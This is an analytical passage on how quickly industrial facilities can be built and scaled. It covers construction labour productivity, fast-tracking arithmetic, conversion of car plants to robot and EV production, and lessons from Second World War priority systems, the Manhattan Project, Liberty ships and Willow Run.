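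It is also hard to separate cause from effect in this research. Hanna, Taylor and Sullivan (2005), in *Impact of Extended Overtime on Construction Labor Productivity*, used questionnaires from 88 projects and found that productivity fell as work weeks and projects grew longer. But projects that are already going badly are more likely to use overtime. Hanna (2004), in *Schedule Compression Effects on Labor Productivity*, compared contractors' actual hours with their estimates, and acknowledged that weather, design changes or a poor estimate can also cause a gap. Weekly measurements are less open to this objection.

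Owners and contractors both have a stake in estimates of lost productivity. The Business Roundtable's members pay for construction and want lower wage bills, while contractors use the estimates to claim compensation from owners.

The Business Roundtable assumed in its figures that workers commute every day. Some observers thought that people who lived beside the site tired less, which might help explain how Hanford's crews kept up seven-day weeks for months.

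### Crowding

Adding workers avoids fatigue, but they need space. Hanna (2004), in *The Stacking of Trades*, used data from electrical contractors to relate efficiency to floor area per worker. There was no efficiency loss at 191 square feet (about 18 square meters), but a 50% loss at 90 square feet.

A floor of 19,100 square feet therefore has room for 100 people at full efficiency, with 191 square feet each. Putting 212 people on it leaves each with 90 square feet, and together they do the work of 106. The owner pays more than twice the wages for 6% more output. The relationship holds only between those two densities and for jobs of up to 150,000 working hours, so it may not apply to a very large plant.

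Crowding is worst near the end of a project. In a survey of electrical contractors, nearly half of the overlap between trades fell in the last quarter of construction, when electricians, pipe fitters and others all need the same rooms. In the example, crowding would affect the fit-out more than the foundations.

A second shift reduces crowding by letting another crew use the same space at a different time. The Business Roundtable also found that two or three shifts were often more productive than long overtime. The first shift has to hand over properly, so Hanna recommends that foremen overlap by an hour at each end, or that the second shift do separate work elsewhere. Assembling parts off site, as the suppliers of xAI's racks did, is another way to reduce crowding.

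The extra workers also have to be available. One schedule that Kelley and Walker described needed 27 mechanics when there were only eight. Fitting the work to eight people made the critical path about 20% longer.

### Starting before the design is ready

Fast-tracking, or overlapping tasks that would normally be done in sequence, can shorten a project without extra crews, but it risks rework. The basic critical path method does not include overlap because Kelley and Walker assumed that each task ends before the next begins. A planner who wants to overlap two tasks has to divide them into smaller ones.

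The best amount of overlap depends on how quickly the risk of rework grows. Suppose crews at the invented factory start the foundations *x* weeks before the drawings are final, and each week of head start adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a design change that ruins all the early work. They finish *x* weeks sooner if there is no such change; otherwise they have to start again and save no time. The average saving is therefore *x* × (1 − 0.1*x*) weeks.

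Starting work two weeks early saves 1.6 weeks on average, and starting five weeks early saves 2.5. Starting eight weeks early saves only 1.6, because the chance of having to redo the work rises to 80%. Five weeks is the best choice for an owner who cares only about speed, even with a 50% chance of rework, so a planner who never has to redo anything is probably starting too late.

An owner who also cares about money should overlap less. If opening a week sooner is worth *V* and redoing a week of work costs *C*, the average net benefit of a head start of *x* weeks is *V* × (*x* − 0.1*x*²) − *C* × 0.1*x*². This is highest when *x* is 5*V*/(*V* + *C*). The best head start is therefore two and a half weeks if *V* equals *C*, and four and a half if *V* is nine times *C*.

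The calculation leaves out demolition. If tearing out the ruined work takes as long as building it did, the head start that finishes the project soonest, on average, drops from five weeks to two and a half. With a head start of more than five weeks, the project would on average finish later than if the crews had waited for the drawings.

The figure of 10 points a week is invented, and it would be much lower for a settled design. At two points a week, starting the whole eight-week foundation job early carries a 16% risk and saves 6.7 weeks on average. The factory would still open at most six weeks sooner, unless work on the power connection also started earlier. Copying an existing design therefore saves time both because the designers have less to draw and because the builders can safely start earlier.

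Builders can also make a late change less damaging, as DuPont did by including spare fuel channels in the B Reactor. There is little measured evidence of how much time overlapping work has saved, and even at Hanford the Manhattan District could not quantify the saving.

### What oil and gas companies pay for speed

Crew studies measure single tasks. Some of the best evidence on whole facilities comes from oil and gas, where many companies build similar plants. *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) examined 459 projects from 1997 to 2010 and estimated how much the cost of each would change if the company built it faster.

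Two researchers estimated that about 88% of the projects they studied could have been both faster and cheaper, contrary to the usual assumption that speed costs extra. On average, finishing a month sooner would have saved $6.3 million. The other 12% were already fast enough that more speed would have raised the cost.

This is consistent with the critical path method. In Kelley and Walker's cost curve, a task is cheapest at its normal duration and costs more if it takes longer, for instance because crews stand idle. Most of the oil and gas projects seem to have taken longer than that cheapest duration. A similar cause may explain why DuPont's two-month saving added no cost.

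The finding is still weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. A project that hits bad ground or a supplier's bankruptcy becomes both late and expensive, and building faster would not have prevented either problem. The abilities associated with efficient speed included management experience and investment in research, which an owner can't acquire quickly. Larger companies and projects in richer, more politically stable countries also did better. The $6.3 million is therefore a poor estimate of what an average company would save by simply ordering its contractors to hurry.

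Speed also seems to be worth a lot to companies. *Speed and Tobin's Q* (Pacheco-De-Almeida, Hawk and Yeung, 2008) studied large oil and gas investments from 1996 to 2005 and estimated that a company whose own abilities let it build a month faster than the industry norm had a market value $214.3 million higher on average. A month was about 5% of the usual time, so the norm was around 20 months.

The $214.3 million is the effect on the whole company, which may build many facilities, so it is not the amount one project could afford to pay to save a month. Investors may also value well-managed companies for reasons other than speed. *The Right Speed and Its Value* (Pacheco-de-Almeida, Hawk and Yeung, 2015), the published article from the same research, found that the benefit of speed varied widely and was larger at companies with better governance, cheaper capital and a greater ability to profit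 from research.

A fast builder can also put off the decision to build. In *Fast-mover advantages*, Hawk, Pacheco-De-Almeida and Yeung (2013) studied companies entering the Atlantic liquefied natural gas market. They argued that fast builders could wait for more information because slower rivals were less likely to enter the market before them. A company that needs 12 months to build a plant can commit a year later than one that needs 24 and still open on the same day. By then it knows more about demand, a benefit that comparisons of construction costs leave out.

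### When a high premium makes sense

An owner should keep paying to shorten the schedule until saving another week costs more than that week is worth. In the example, an owner who earns $3 million from each extra week of operation should build in 36 weeks. At $5 million a week the best build time is 34 weeks, and above $8 million it is 28 weeks, the shortest possible. The value of a week includes any overhead the owner saves by finishing sooner.

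The Colossus sites are an extreme case. Anthropic pays roughly $290 million a week for capacity there, so a very expensive shortcut can pay for itself in days. Owners also have reason to hurry because idle equipment loses value. The servers for a 100-megawatt data center cost $3 billion, at about $30 million per megawatt. If they lose their value evenly over five years, each week they sit uninstalled costs the owner about $11.5 million.

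Sometimes most of the value of finishing early depends on meeting a particular date. Gas from Wilhelmshaven was worth much more before the winter than after it, so paying extra to open in March instead of April would have gained little. In wartime, an owner may even pay for several methods at once, as the Army did at Oak Ridge.

Other builders may pay part of the extra cost. The Business Roundtable described an auction for labor, in which one site's overtime draws workers from neighboring sites, which then lengthen their own hours to keep them. In a survey from the late 1960s, contractors had set up two-thirds of their overtime schedules to attract workers and only a third to keep a project on time or speed it up. The area gained little extra capacity.

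### Tasks that money cannot shorten

Every task has a crash duration, the minimum time that more spending can't reduce. Concrete, for example, needs time to cure. Kelley pointed out that a builder can choose ordinary or quick-setting concrete but nothing in between, so paying more shortens the cure once, and further spending doesn't help. Other tasks are limited by how quickly people can get information, as with the trial runs at Y-12 and the corrections to a new fab's process. Still others have a minimum set by law, such as a public comment period.

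The invented factory's shortest possible build time of 28 weeks depends only on these limits. If every time saving cost half as much, the owner would spend $32 million instead of $64 million, but the factory would still open on the same day.

Removing tasks shortens the project more than crashing them does. At a site that already has a shell and a power connection, only fit-out and commissioning remain. They take 22 weeks at the normal pace, six weeks less than the fully crashed new site and without the $64 million premium. Crashing both would cut the time to 14 weeks for $26 million.

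## Starting from an existing building, site or power connection

The invented factory could open in 22 weeks instead of 42 on a site with both a shell and a power connection. With only a shell, crews skip 20 weeks of work on the foundations and the building, but the power connection still takes 30 weeks, so the factory opens after 36 weeks. A power connection alone saves no time, because construction and commissioning still take 42 weeks.

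An empty building without electricity is worth less to a builder in a hurry than its size suggests. Reusing a building can also add work, because crews usually have to remove what the last owner left behind.

### What a builder can inherit

The table lists eight kinds of asset and the earlier builds that started with them.

| Asset | Work it removes | Builds that started with it |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Foundations, steel, walls and roof | Colossus, Colossus 2 |
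| Power | Lines, substations and the wait for a connection | Hanford, S-50 (steam), Colossus (in part) |
| Water and gas | Pipes and intakes | Colossus, Hanford (the river only) |
| Transport links | Roads, railroads and docks | Hanford (rail), Wilhelmshaven (a jetty to extend) |
| Permits | Studies, hearings and reviews | Wilhelmshaven (a noise study) |
| Trained workers | Recruitment and training | Kumamoto, Hanford's D and F reactors |
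| Proven design | Design work and much of the fault-finding | S-50, Tesla Shanghai, Kumamoto, D and F |
| Supplier base | Finding and testing suppliers | Tesla Shanghai, Colossus |

The permits row is nearly empty because the fast builders mostly got exemptions or quick reviews instead of taking over someone else's approvals. The last two rows differ from the rest because any number of factories can use the same design at once, and a supplier can serve many customers until its capacity runs out, but only one builder can move into an empty warehouse.

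### Ford's plant in Louisville

A working car plant comes with most of these assets. The Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that fully retooling one in the United States would take 6 to 10 months, compared with two years or more to build a new plant in most Western countries. In China, where Denain and Rivière think a new factory can take as little as 6 to 9 months, they expect conversion to save little time.

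Denain and Rivière's example is Ford's assembly plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which they say switched from gasoline to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. But the switch was far from finished when they published their report in April 2026. Kothari (2025), in *Ford's Historic Louisville Assembly Plant To Shut Down For EV Transformation*, reported that the plant's last working day was due to be December 17, 2025, only four months earlier. The figure seems to come from a forecast made a year before their report, when the local television station WDRB reported that union representatives expected the plant to close for that long. Ford did not confirm the forecast, according to Ford Authority (2025).

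Ford (2026) says the building was an empty shell by February 2026. The company plans to build prototypes with production parts in the first quarter of 2027, 12 to 15 months after the shutdown, and trucks for customers later that year, at least 15 months after the shutdown. Goodlede's *Kentucky factory that built gas cars for 70 years is now EV-only* notes that Ford called the retooling complete in August, about eight months after the shutdown, then corrected itself to say work was still under way. In November, Ford (2026) shipped the first battery cells to Louisville for the prototypes.

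Tesla's Texas factory took 21 months from ground-breaking to first deliveries. Ford's Louisville plant will be at most six months faster, and no faster if its first deliveries don't come until mid-September 2027.

The main reason is probably that Ford kept so little. Crews hauled away nearly 25,000 tons of scrap metal and poured 230,000 square feet of new concrete, about 8% of the plant's floor area. They are installing a new production system in which workers assemble the front, rear and battery sections of the truck separately and then join them. The truck and the Michigan plant that makes its batteries are also new, so the building may not determine when production starts. An ordinary model change would be quicker, but a carmaker that switched to an entirely different product would be in much the same position as Ford.

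Ford is also converting a battery plant in Glendale, Kentucky, from making car batteries to making batteries that store electricity for the grid. Although the products are similar, removing the old equipment and retooling will take at least 16 months, according to ClubAlfa's *Ford dumps 1,600 workers as BlueOval SK battery plant goes dark*.

### From cars to robots at Fremont

Tesla converted part of its Fremont factory much faster. EVXL's *Tesla Builds Last Model S And Model X At Fremont* (2026) dates the last cars from the old line to May 9, 2026. Tesla then stripped out the line in 46 days, according to Dnistran's *See How Tesla Tore Down The Model S Factory To Build Robots*. On October 21, less than five and a half months after the last car, the company said it had started making its humanoid robot, Optimus, in the same space.

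Reaching the planned output will take much longer, at least 17 months from the last car. Most of a line designed for a million robots a year is in place, but Musk said it would need at least another year to reach that rate (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Tesla expects to deliver the first robots to other companies around the end of 2027.

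The Fremont site gave Tesla a building shell, power and transport links, but Optimus still lacked a proven design and a supplier base. Tesla's engineers are still changing the robot's hands and have doubts about the reliability of its custom gears. An electric carmaker can buy wheels, mirrors and windshields from existing suppliers, but Musk told Tesla investors that no supply chain existed for Optimus. The robot has about 10,000 parts, and the slowest supplier will set the rate of production, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026).

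### A billion robots a year

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd considers what would happen if the whole car industry made this switch. He points out that American carmakers switched to making planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War.

Todd uses weight to estimate how many humanoid robots could be made in place of cars. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which weigh 135 billion kilograms at 1,500 kilograms each. The same weight of material would make almost 1.7 billion robots at about 80 kilograms each. Todd assumes that conversion is 50% efficient, which leaves about 840 million robots, or about nine for every car given up. He rounds the total to a billion a year, perhaps reached in under five years, without counting any help from AI.

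Readers of the essay objected that a robot has many more motors and joints per kilogram than a car, so each kilogram needs more work. Todd agreed that halving the estimate would be reasonable, but said robots' lighter parts may be easier to make.

Estimates based on floor space are much lower. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory could make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, compared with about 0.1 vehicles for a car factory. At roughly one robot per car, converting every car plant in the world would yield about 80 million robots a year. Their estimate assumes that a factory run by the company Agility will reach 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year. The factory now makes 150 to 500.

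Fremont will be a good test of both ratios. The old line could make 100,000 cars a year, according to Digital Today (2026), so a million robots a year would be ten for each car, close to Todd's ratio. Until Tesla gets near that rate, it is hard to rule out a factor of ten in either direction.

The supply of parts is a more serious problem for Todd's estimate. A robot's joints need reducers, precision gears that lower a motor's speed and increase its turning force. Denain and Rivière calculate that current world output of reducers could supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any. A billion robots would need 2,000 times as many. Factories that make car gearboxes could perhaps switch to reducers, but even with a huge jump in demand, Denain and Rivière expect output to rise only 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

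Batteries look like a smaller obstacle. Todd gives Optimus's power use as 0.3 kilowatts, so eight hours of work takes 2.4 kilowatt-hours. Batteries of that size for a billion robots would hold 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours, and the world already makes about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year. This suggests that making a billion robots a year would take much less lithium than the ten times current world production that one suggestion put forward.

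The pace would also be unprecedented. Denain and Rivière put humanoid production at about 16,000 in 2025, so reaching a billion in five years would mean multiplying output by nine every year. The fastest wartime growth they list is in American synthetic rubber, where output multiplied by 4.65 a year. At that rate, reaching a billion humanoids would take just over seven years.

Converting car plants also means giving up cars. Tesla gave up very few at Fremont, because it was selling only about 30,000 a year from the old line. Converting every car plant would mean giving up 90 million a year. Todd replied that converting half the plants would still yield half a billion robots, but by Denain and Rivière's ratio it would yield about 40 million. Scarcer cars would also be more valuable, giving the remaining carmakers a reason not to convert.

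Converted car plants could therefore plausibly assemble tens of millions of robots a year. A billion within five years is unlikely without AI's help, because most of the factories that would make the parts do not exist yet.

### Old power stations

For a data center, the grid connection can be worth more than the building. A retired power station usually still has transmission lines, a substation and a cooling water supply. *Retired and Retiring Coal Plants Offer the Grid's Fastest Path* (White, 2026) argues that such sites are the quickest way to add capacity to the American grid. This is plausible because a large new connection can take four years or more.

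These connections suit new power plants better than data centers. The lines can carry electricity in either direction, but the region has lost the old station's output, so the utility may have to find more power before it can serve a large new customer.

The two available examples are less clear-cut than White's argument. The old Duke Energy station at Southaven mainly gave xAI a place to generate its own electricity, since Colossus 2 still had no utility power in May 2026.

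The other site is a former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, where developers announced a $100 billion data center campus in July 2026 (Tamborrino, 2026, *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*). Enrichment uses a lot of electricity, as it did at Oak Ridge, so the site probably has strong transmission lines. But the plan still includes 4.6 gigawatts of dedicated generation (Patel, 2026, *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site*), so an old connection can at best help a campus of that size start sooner.

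### How long the stock of sites would last

At an annual output of 0.1 vehicles per square foot, making 90 million cars a year takes about 900 million square feet of factory space, equal to 300 plants the size of the one in Louisville. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 110 million square feet, about an eighth of that. They consider 5 to 10 million a year plausible by the end of 2030 if demand jumps at the end of 2027. Car plants have more than enough floor space for a first wave of robot factories on that scale.

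Owners would convert the best candidates first, which are the plants they have little other use for. Fremont's old line was running at less than a third of its capacity, sales of Louisville's gasoline SUV were falling, and Glendale had more battery capacity than Ford needed. Later conversions would mean closing plants that still made a profit.

xAI's sites near Memphis may show the same pattern on a small scale, from a shell with some grid power at Colossus to a shell alone at Colossus 2 and then new construction. Old power stations are harder to count than car plants, because a builder needs a spare connection, enough land and often a gas supply in the same place.

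Rapid growth would quickly use up even a large stock of existing buildings. Converting every car plant would raise output from 10 million robots a year to about 80 million on Denain and Rivière's ratio, which is only three doublings. Todd's ratio would allow a little over three more. If output doubled every year, the tenfold difference between the ratios would change the date when the plants ran out by less than four years. One doubling after they ran out, half of all robot production would be in new buildings, and after two doublings, three-quarters.

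The shortage of sites therefore matters little in the first wave of an expansion, but the pace of later waves depends on how quickly builders can put up new factories. Running out of old plants to convert would change little in China, where builders can put up a new factory in under a year. Western countries would lose more time, although if Louisville is typical, conversion doesn't save them much more than six months.

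## Whether fast builds can be repeated or run in parallel

Once no plants are left to convert, an industrial expansion depends on how fast builders can put up new factories and how many they can put up at the same time. A company that has built one factory quickly may be able to build another, but whether a hundred companies can all do it in the same year is a separate question.

The earlier cases are mostly evidence about whether fast builds can be repeated. DuPont's second and third reactors at Hanford, Tesla's Megafactory and xAI's Colossus 2 were all repeat attempts, and all were fast. But each builder had priority access to something scarce, whether wartime materials, officials' attention or most of a rental company's turbines. The best evidence on whether many fast builds can run in parallel comes from the American economy during the Second World War, when thousands of urgent projects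 competed for the same steel, valves and machinists.

### The arithmetic of jumping a queue

Priority works for one builder but not for many, as an invented example shows. A manufacturer makes 100 large transformers a year and has 300 orders waiting, so a new customer waits three years. If the government moves that customer to the front, the customer saves three years, but each of the 300 others waits an extra 3.65 days, for a combined delay of three years.

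The move may still be worthwhile if three years matter more to that customer than four days matter to each of the others. But if 100 customers get the same priority, the last of them waits a year, and if everyone gets it, the last customer waits three years again.

### When every order was urgent

The American government went through roughly this sequence between 1940 and 1942. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes a system in which officials rated contracts A, B or C, with ten grades of each, and manufacturers had to complete the higher-rated ones first. Many officials rated every contract A-1 so that they could not be blamed for a delay. Prime contractors could also rate the orders they placed with suppliers, and they had the same incentive to rate them highly.

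An A-1 rating soon became little more than a "hunting license" for materials. In November 1941 officials split it into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added higher ratings, up to AAA.

Manufacturers had to fill orders with the same top rating by date. According to *Full Tide of War*, part of the federal Budget Bureau's official history, the Navy might therefore get electrical equipment for ships that were a year from launch, while the Army waited for something it needed at once. In the summer and fall of 1942, scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines shut down briefly because materials had stopped arriving.

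### The feasibility dispute

The military had ordered more than the country could make, and better ratings could not have solved that. In January 1942 the War Production Board, the new civilian agency in charge of war industry, added up the armed services' programs for the year, which came to about $60 billion. The board estimated that the economy could supply about $40 billion.

Two of the board's economists, Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan, pressed the point by analyzing the labor force and gross national product, the value of everything the country produces, according to *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001). Adding up the whole economy exposed a conflict that no single procurement officer could see, because each program looked possible by itself. Kuznets set out the problem in a memo in March, and in October Nathan reported that the plans for 1943 had reached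 $115 billion and were impossible.

The Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of a book about the dispute, lists General Somervell, Admiral Robinson and Undersecretary of War Robert Patterson on the other side. All three had military programs to defend. Nathan's Planning Committee had no operating responsibilities, as the War Production Board (1946) noted when it published the committee's minutes, so it had less reason to favor any one program.

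The military gave way in stages. In February 1942 the Army's supply program for the year stood at $62 billion. The Army cut it to $38 billion by the end of May and, after a small increase, to $31 billion in November, roughly what it received. Total war production for 1942 was $44 billion, about 10% more than the $40 billion the board's economists had estimated. The services' plans were about 36% too high.

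Starting more factories than suppliers can equip can reduce the number that open. Suppose five factories each need ten transformers and only 30 are available. If the supplier divides them equally, each factory gets six and none can open. Canceling two of the factories lets the other three open.

*Full Tide of War* describes cases of the same waste. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months, while the Navy badly needed steel for antisubmarine escort ships. Some supply officers were rushing to finish goods that would then have sat in storage for two years. Nathan's committee found that factories were ahead of schedule on the easy items and behind on the hard ones, though usable equipment required both.

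### Rationing steel, copper and aluminum

In November 1942 the War Production Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which replaced the queue for steel, copper and aluminum with a ration. The Army, the Navy and other large claimants told the board how much of each metal they needed. The board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each claimant an allotment. Each claimant had to fit its programs to its allotment and divide it among its main contractors, who passed shares down to their suppliers. Metal mills filled only orders that carried an allotment number.

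A claimant could no longer get more steel just by calling its orders urgent, although it could still exaggerate its needs. In the last quarter of 1943, claimants asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27% more than the estimated supply. The board allotted them 16.7 million.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that the plan came too late to explain the success of American war production, though many historians have credited it. When the plan became compulsory in July 1943, monthly munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. They suggest that production started slowly simply because the factories had to be built and equipped, and compare the boom to a gold rush, in which high profits drew in companies and workers.

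Their dates make a convincing case about the plan itself, but they do not show that central coordination was useless. The large cuts to military programs came in 1942, well before the plan took effect, and by mid-1943 the excess demand for metals had largely gone. Those cuts and the new capacity probably did more than rationing to reduce it. The Budget Bureau's history gives a more favorable account of the planners, but the bureau had helped draft some of the orders it describes.

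Rationing metal also failed to end the shortage of components. A shipyard could have all the steel it needed and still lack valves, motors or turbines. Ships, aircraft plants and the new synthetic rubber factories all needed pumps, blowers and heat exchangers, so speeding up one program took parts from another. In February 1943 the board therefore began setting delivery schedules for the scarcest components. An expansion of data centers or factories today would be more likely to run short of components such as transformers than of steel.

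Building everything at once was also inefficient. Kuznets estimated that in the first half of 1943 the war industries were about 75% as efficient as comparable civilian industries had been in 1939, because new factories, such as those making tanks, had not had time to work out the best methods.

### What the Manhattan Project took from others

The Manhattan Project could claim top priority for supplies. Its basic rating in July 1942 was only AA-3, the same as other war construction, which helped hide its importance. That September it got permission to rate individual orders AAA when it could not otherwise get the goods in time. In a 1965 interview published by the Nuclear Museum, James Conant, one of the project's science administrators, called this one of the project's turning points.

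In early 1943, the Manhattan Project needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric, but 80% of the company's orders already had an AA-1 priority rating, according to the Manhattan District. An AA-3 order would have gone behind nearly all of them. The project raised its order to AAA and got the equipment on time.

The AAA priority rating kept its value because officials rarely used it. From October 1944 to February 1945, AAA orders nationwide totaled about $22 million, less than 0.1% of munitions output at that year's rate. The Manhattan Project accounted for 41% of them. Even so, the project's AAA orders over its lifetime came to about $77 million, less than 4% of its cost.

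Other programs paid for this in delays:

- At Allis-Chalmers, which made pumps for the K-25 uranium plant, the government moved about 300 machinists from the company's main factory to the one making the pumps.
- At Duriron, a valve maker in Ohio, the project reserved about 95% of the capacity for machining alloy steel. That conflicted with orders for aviation fuel, ammunition chemicals and tire cord.
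- At Thordarson, an electrical company in Chicago, the project took over nearly the whole output for about a year. More than 100 of its own orders there were rated AAA, and each contractor insisted that its job was the most important in the war. The ratings had inflated inside a single project.

The Manhattan District acknowledged that its late, urgent orders disrupted production in various factories and delayed other important programs. It did not add up the delays, so it is not known how much its speed set back the rest of the war effort.

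To avoid waiting for manufacturers, the project also obtained about 4,000 used machine tools, in addition to 5,000 new ones. When manufacturers quoted four to six months to deliver 70 tools that Los Alamos needed, officers found them at an aircraft plant that was losing its contracts and stationed a man there to stop anyone else from taking them.

Oak Ridge also received priority for labor. The electricians' union, IBEW, says its president worked with Patterson on a plan to recruit electricians for the site, which included help toward travel and the transfer of their seniority.

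A second Manhattan Project running at the same time could not have had the same help. The first used 95% of Duriron's machine shop, and an AAA priority rating speeds up an order much less when the order ahead of it is also rated AAA.

### Liberty ships

The Liberty ship is the best evidence from World War II on whether fast builds can be repeated. American yards built more than 2,700 of these simple cargo vessels to nearly the same design. The first ones took around 230 days each, but the average eventually fell to about 42 days.

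The record is far shorter than the 42-day average. In November 1942 a yard in Richmond, California, launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying its keel, as a publicity stunt. Workers had assembled large sections of the ship beforehand, and they still had to finish fitting it out after the launch. The yard also concentrated people and materials on this one hull, which it could not do for every hull at once. The average is much better evidence of what the industry could do, because it covers ships from many yards, built largely by people who had never worked in a shipyard before.

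The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* records that shipyard employment grew from 168,000 in June 1940 to 1.72 million in December 1943. Employment had fallen by 16% by the end of 1944, yet the yards delivered about 30% more naval tonnage and slightly more merchant ships that year than in 1943. The bureau credited most of the improvement to experience with the same or similar designs. It also warned that the savings stopped when a yard changed designs, as many did when they moved from the Liberty ship to its successor, the Victory ship.

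The fall from 230 days to 42 overstates what practice alone can do. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used archive records of the yards' investment in equipment and found that including it changed the estimates of learning, because yards that looked more experienced were also better equipped. He also found that part of the measured rise in productivity came from lower quality. Practice still clearly mattered. For example, long production runs made it worthwhile to prepare standard templates for cutting parts.

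The gains seem to have lasted. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better records and found that shipyards forgot what they had learned much more slowly than earlier researchers had concluded, and possibly not at all. This is encouraging for any builder that has to expand its workforce quickly. Hanford after the war is a counterexample, since the new manager could not match DuPont's schedules, but there the organization had changed.

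Builders get fewer chances to practice on factories than on ships. Economists usually describe learning as a fixed percentage gain each time total output doubles. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling cuts the build time of a factory by 15%, starting from 24 months. The eighth factory would take about 15 months and the 64th about nine. But a company that started eight factories on the same day would need 24 months for each, because none of its crews could learn from a finished one. Building in parallel therefore gives up some of the gains from learning, and the first factories in a rushed expansion may be slow to build.

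### Willow Run

Unlike a delivered ship, a newly built factory still has to reach its intended output. Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, took far longer to reach that output than to build. Ford began construction in March 1941, according to SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*. Airplanes Online's *B-24 Liberator Willow Run Assembly Plant*, an enthusiasts' page, reports that the plant was ready to train workers six months later and completed its first bomber on October 1, 1942.

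Ford had promised a bomber an hour. The Henry Ford museum's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* dates that rate to April 1944, when the plant built 453 aircraft in 468 working hours. That was about 37 months after construction began. The first six months of construction made up only about a sixth of that time, so putting up the building overnight would have let Ford reach its target at most six months sooner.

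Ford's Willow Run plant was slow to reach its planned output, largely because the government kept changing the bomber's design. Ford's methods depended on making the same thing repeatedly, and each design change required slow, expensive alterations to the assembly line. By 1943 critics were calling the plant "Will it Run". Tesla's Megafactory also took much longer to reach its planned output than it took to build.

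A factory that takes three years to reach full output can easily miss the demand it was built for. In September 1944 Ford was planning to make 650 bombers a month when the government sharply cut its orders, because the war against Japan needed a newer aircraft. The plant had reached its original target only five months earlier. It still produced 6,792 complete bombers in total, plus kits for another 1,893.

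### How fast output has grown after a shock

Denain and Rivière compared production growth before and after several sudden jumps in demand. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year before and after each jump, and the ratio between the two.

| Product | Before the shock | After the shock | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
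| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The range given for typical acceleration, 1.4 to 2.2, excludes both rubber and drones. These exclusions matter because there are so few cases. Rubber may be the closest match for a brand-new industry because it started from almost nothing, but it took four years to build up even with ample government money and wartime urgency.

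The wartime rates may also be hard to match in an economy with few idle workers. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that munitions output grew faster in months when more people were unemployed. A government at war can also order whole industries to change what they make. However, robots that could replace much human labor might attract more investment than any of these products did.

If demand for humanoid robots jumps at the end of 2027, the typical acceleration would bring production to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière's estimate, based on factories and parts, is only 5 to 10 million because much of 2028 would be spent building capacity. The lower estimate is more believable, since a growth rate taken from other products doesn't account for a shortage of gears.

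### Twenty factories and 40,000 builders

Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. At 2,000 builders per factory, construction would take 40,000 people, and running the factories afterward would take another 40,000 to 120,000.

The estimate of 20 factories may be too high. It starts from 110 million square feet of floor space, which 11 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, at about 10 million square feet each, would provide. But the estimated number of builders per factory looks low. Kajima hired 7,000 people for one chip factory in Kumamoto, and Hanford's workforce peaked at about 45,000. At 7,000 builders each, 20 factories would need 140,000.

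Even that is a small number for a large economy. In the two years after December 1941, American shipyards added an average of nearly 49,000 workers a month. Three months of hiring at that pace would supply 140,000 people. Staggering the work would also help. If each factory takes a year and half of them start a year later, the same crews can build both halves and learn from their mistakes in the first.

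The total number of workers is therefore unlikely to stop a first wave of robot factories, but shortages of particular skills and equipment could.

### Transformers, turbines and electricians

Large power transformers are the clearest current example of a long queue. Buyers wait two to four years, but manufacturing takes only about three months of that time. A single project given priority could in principle get a transformer in a few months, as the Manhattan Project got its equipment from General Electric. Twenty such projects might also be able to, if each needed only a few transformers. But if every data center and factory had the same priority, the average wait would not fall until manufacturers expanded.

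Gas turbines have the same problem. xAI avoided the wait by renting turbines, but it took up two-thirds of its main supplier's order book, so that supplier could not have served a second customer of that size. Chipmakers face a similar limit with lithography tools.

Skilled workers can move to a new project, but that leaves fewer of them elsewhere. Many of the workers TSMC brought to Arizona from Texas may now find jobs at home, because companies are planning chip factories in Texas too. Training replacements is slow, since an American electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years. A builder can divide the work so that newcomers do the simpler parts, as the shipyards did, but qualified workers still have to connect and test high-voltage equipment.

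Higher pay mostly determines which projects get the existing electricians. The high wages at the Kumamoto chip factory helped that project and presumably hurt others that needed the same workers. Over several years, higher pay also attracts trainees, so the shortage need not be permanent.

### Where fast building is ordinary

China is the strongest evidence that a whole industrial base can build quickly. Denain and Rivière put the usual time for a new factory there at 10 to 12 months, half the usual Western time or less. The fastest Chinese projects take six to nine months, but the usual time is more useful here because it suggests that companies other than Tesla can build fast in China, even without a mayor's personal attention.

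This shows that speed doesn't always depend on taking resources from everyone else. If Chinese builders routinely finish in under a year, the country must have enough contractors, equipment makers and inspectors to serve many projects at once. Denain and Rivière point out that Chinese suppliers, assemblers and customers in robotics are often in the same industrial clusters, so they can solve problems together quickly.

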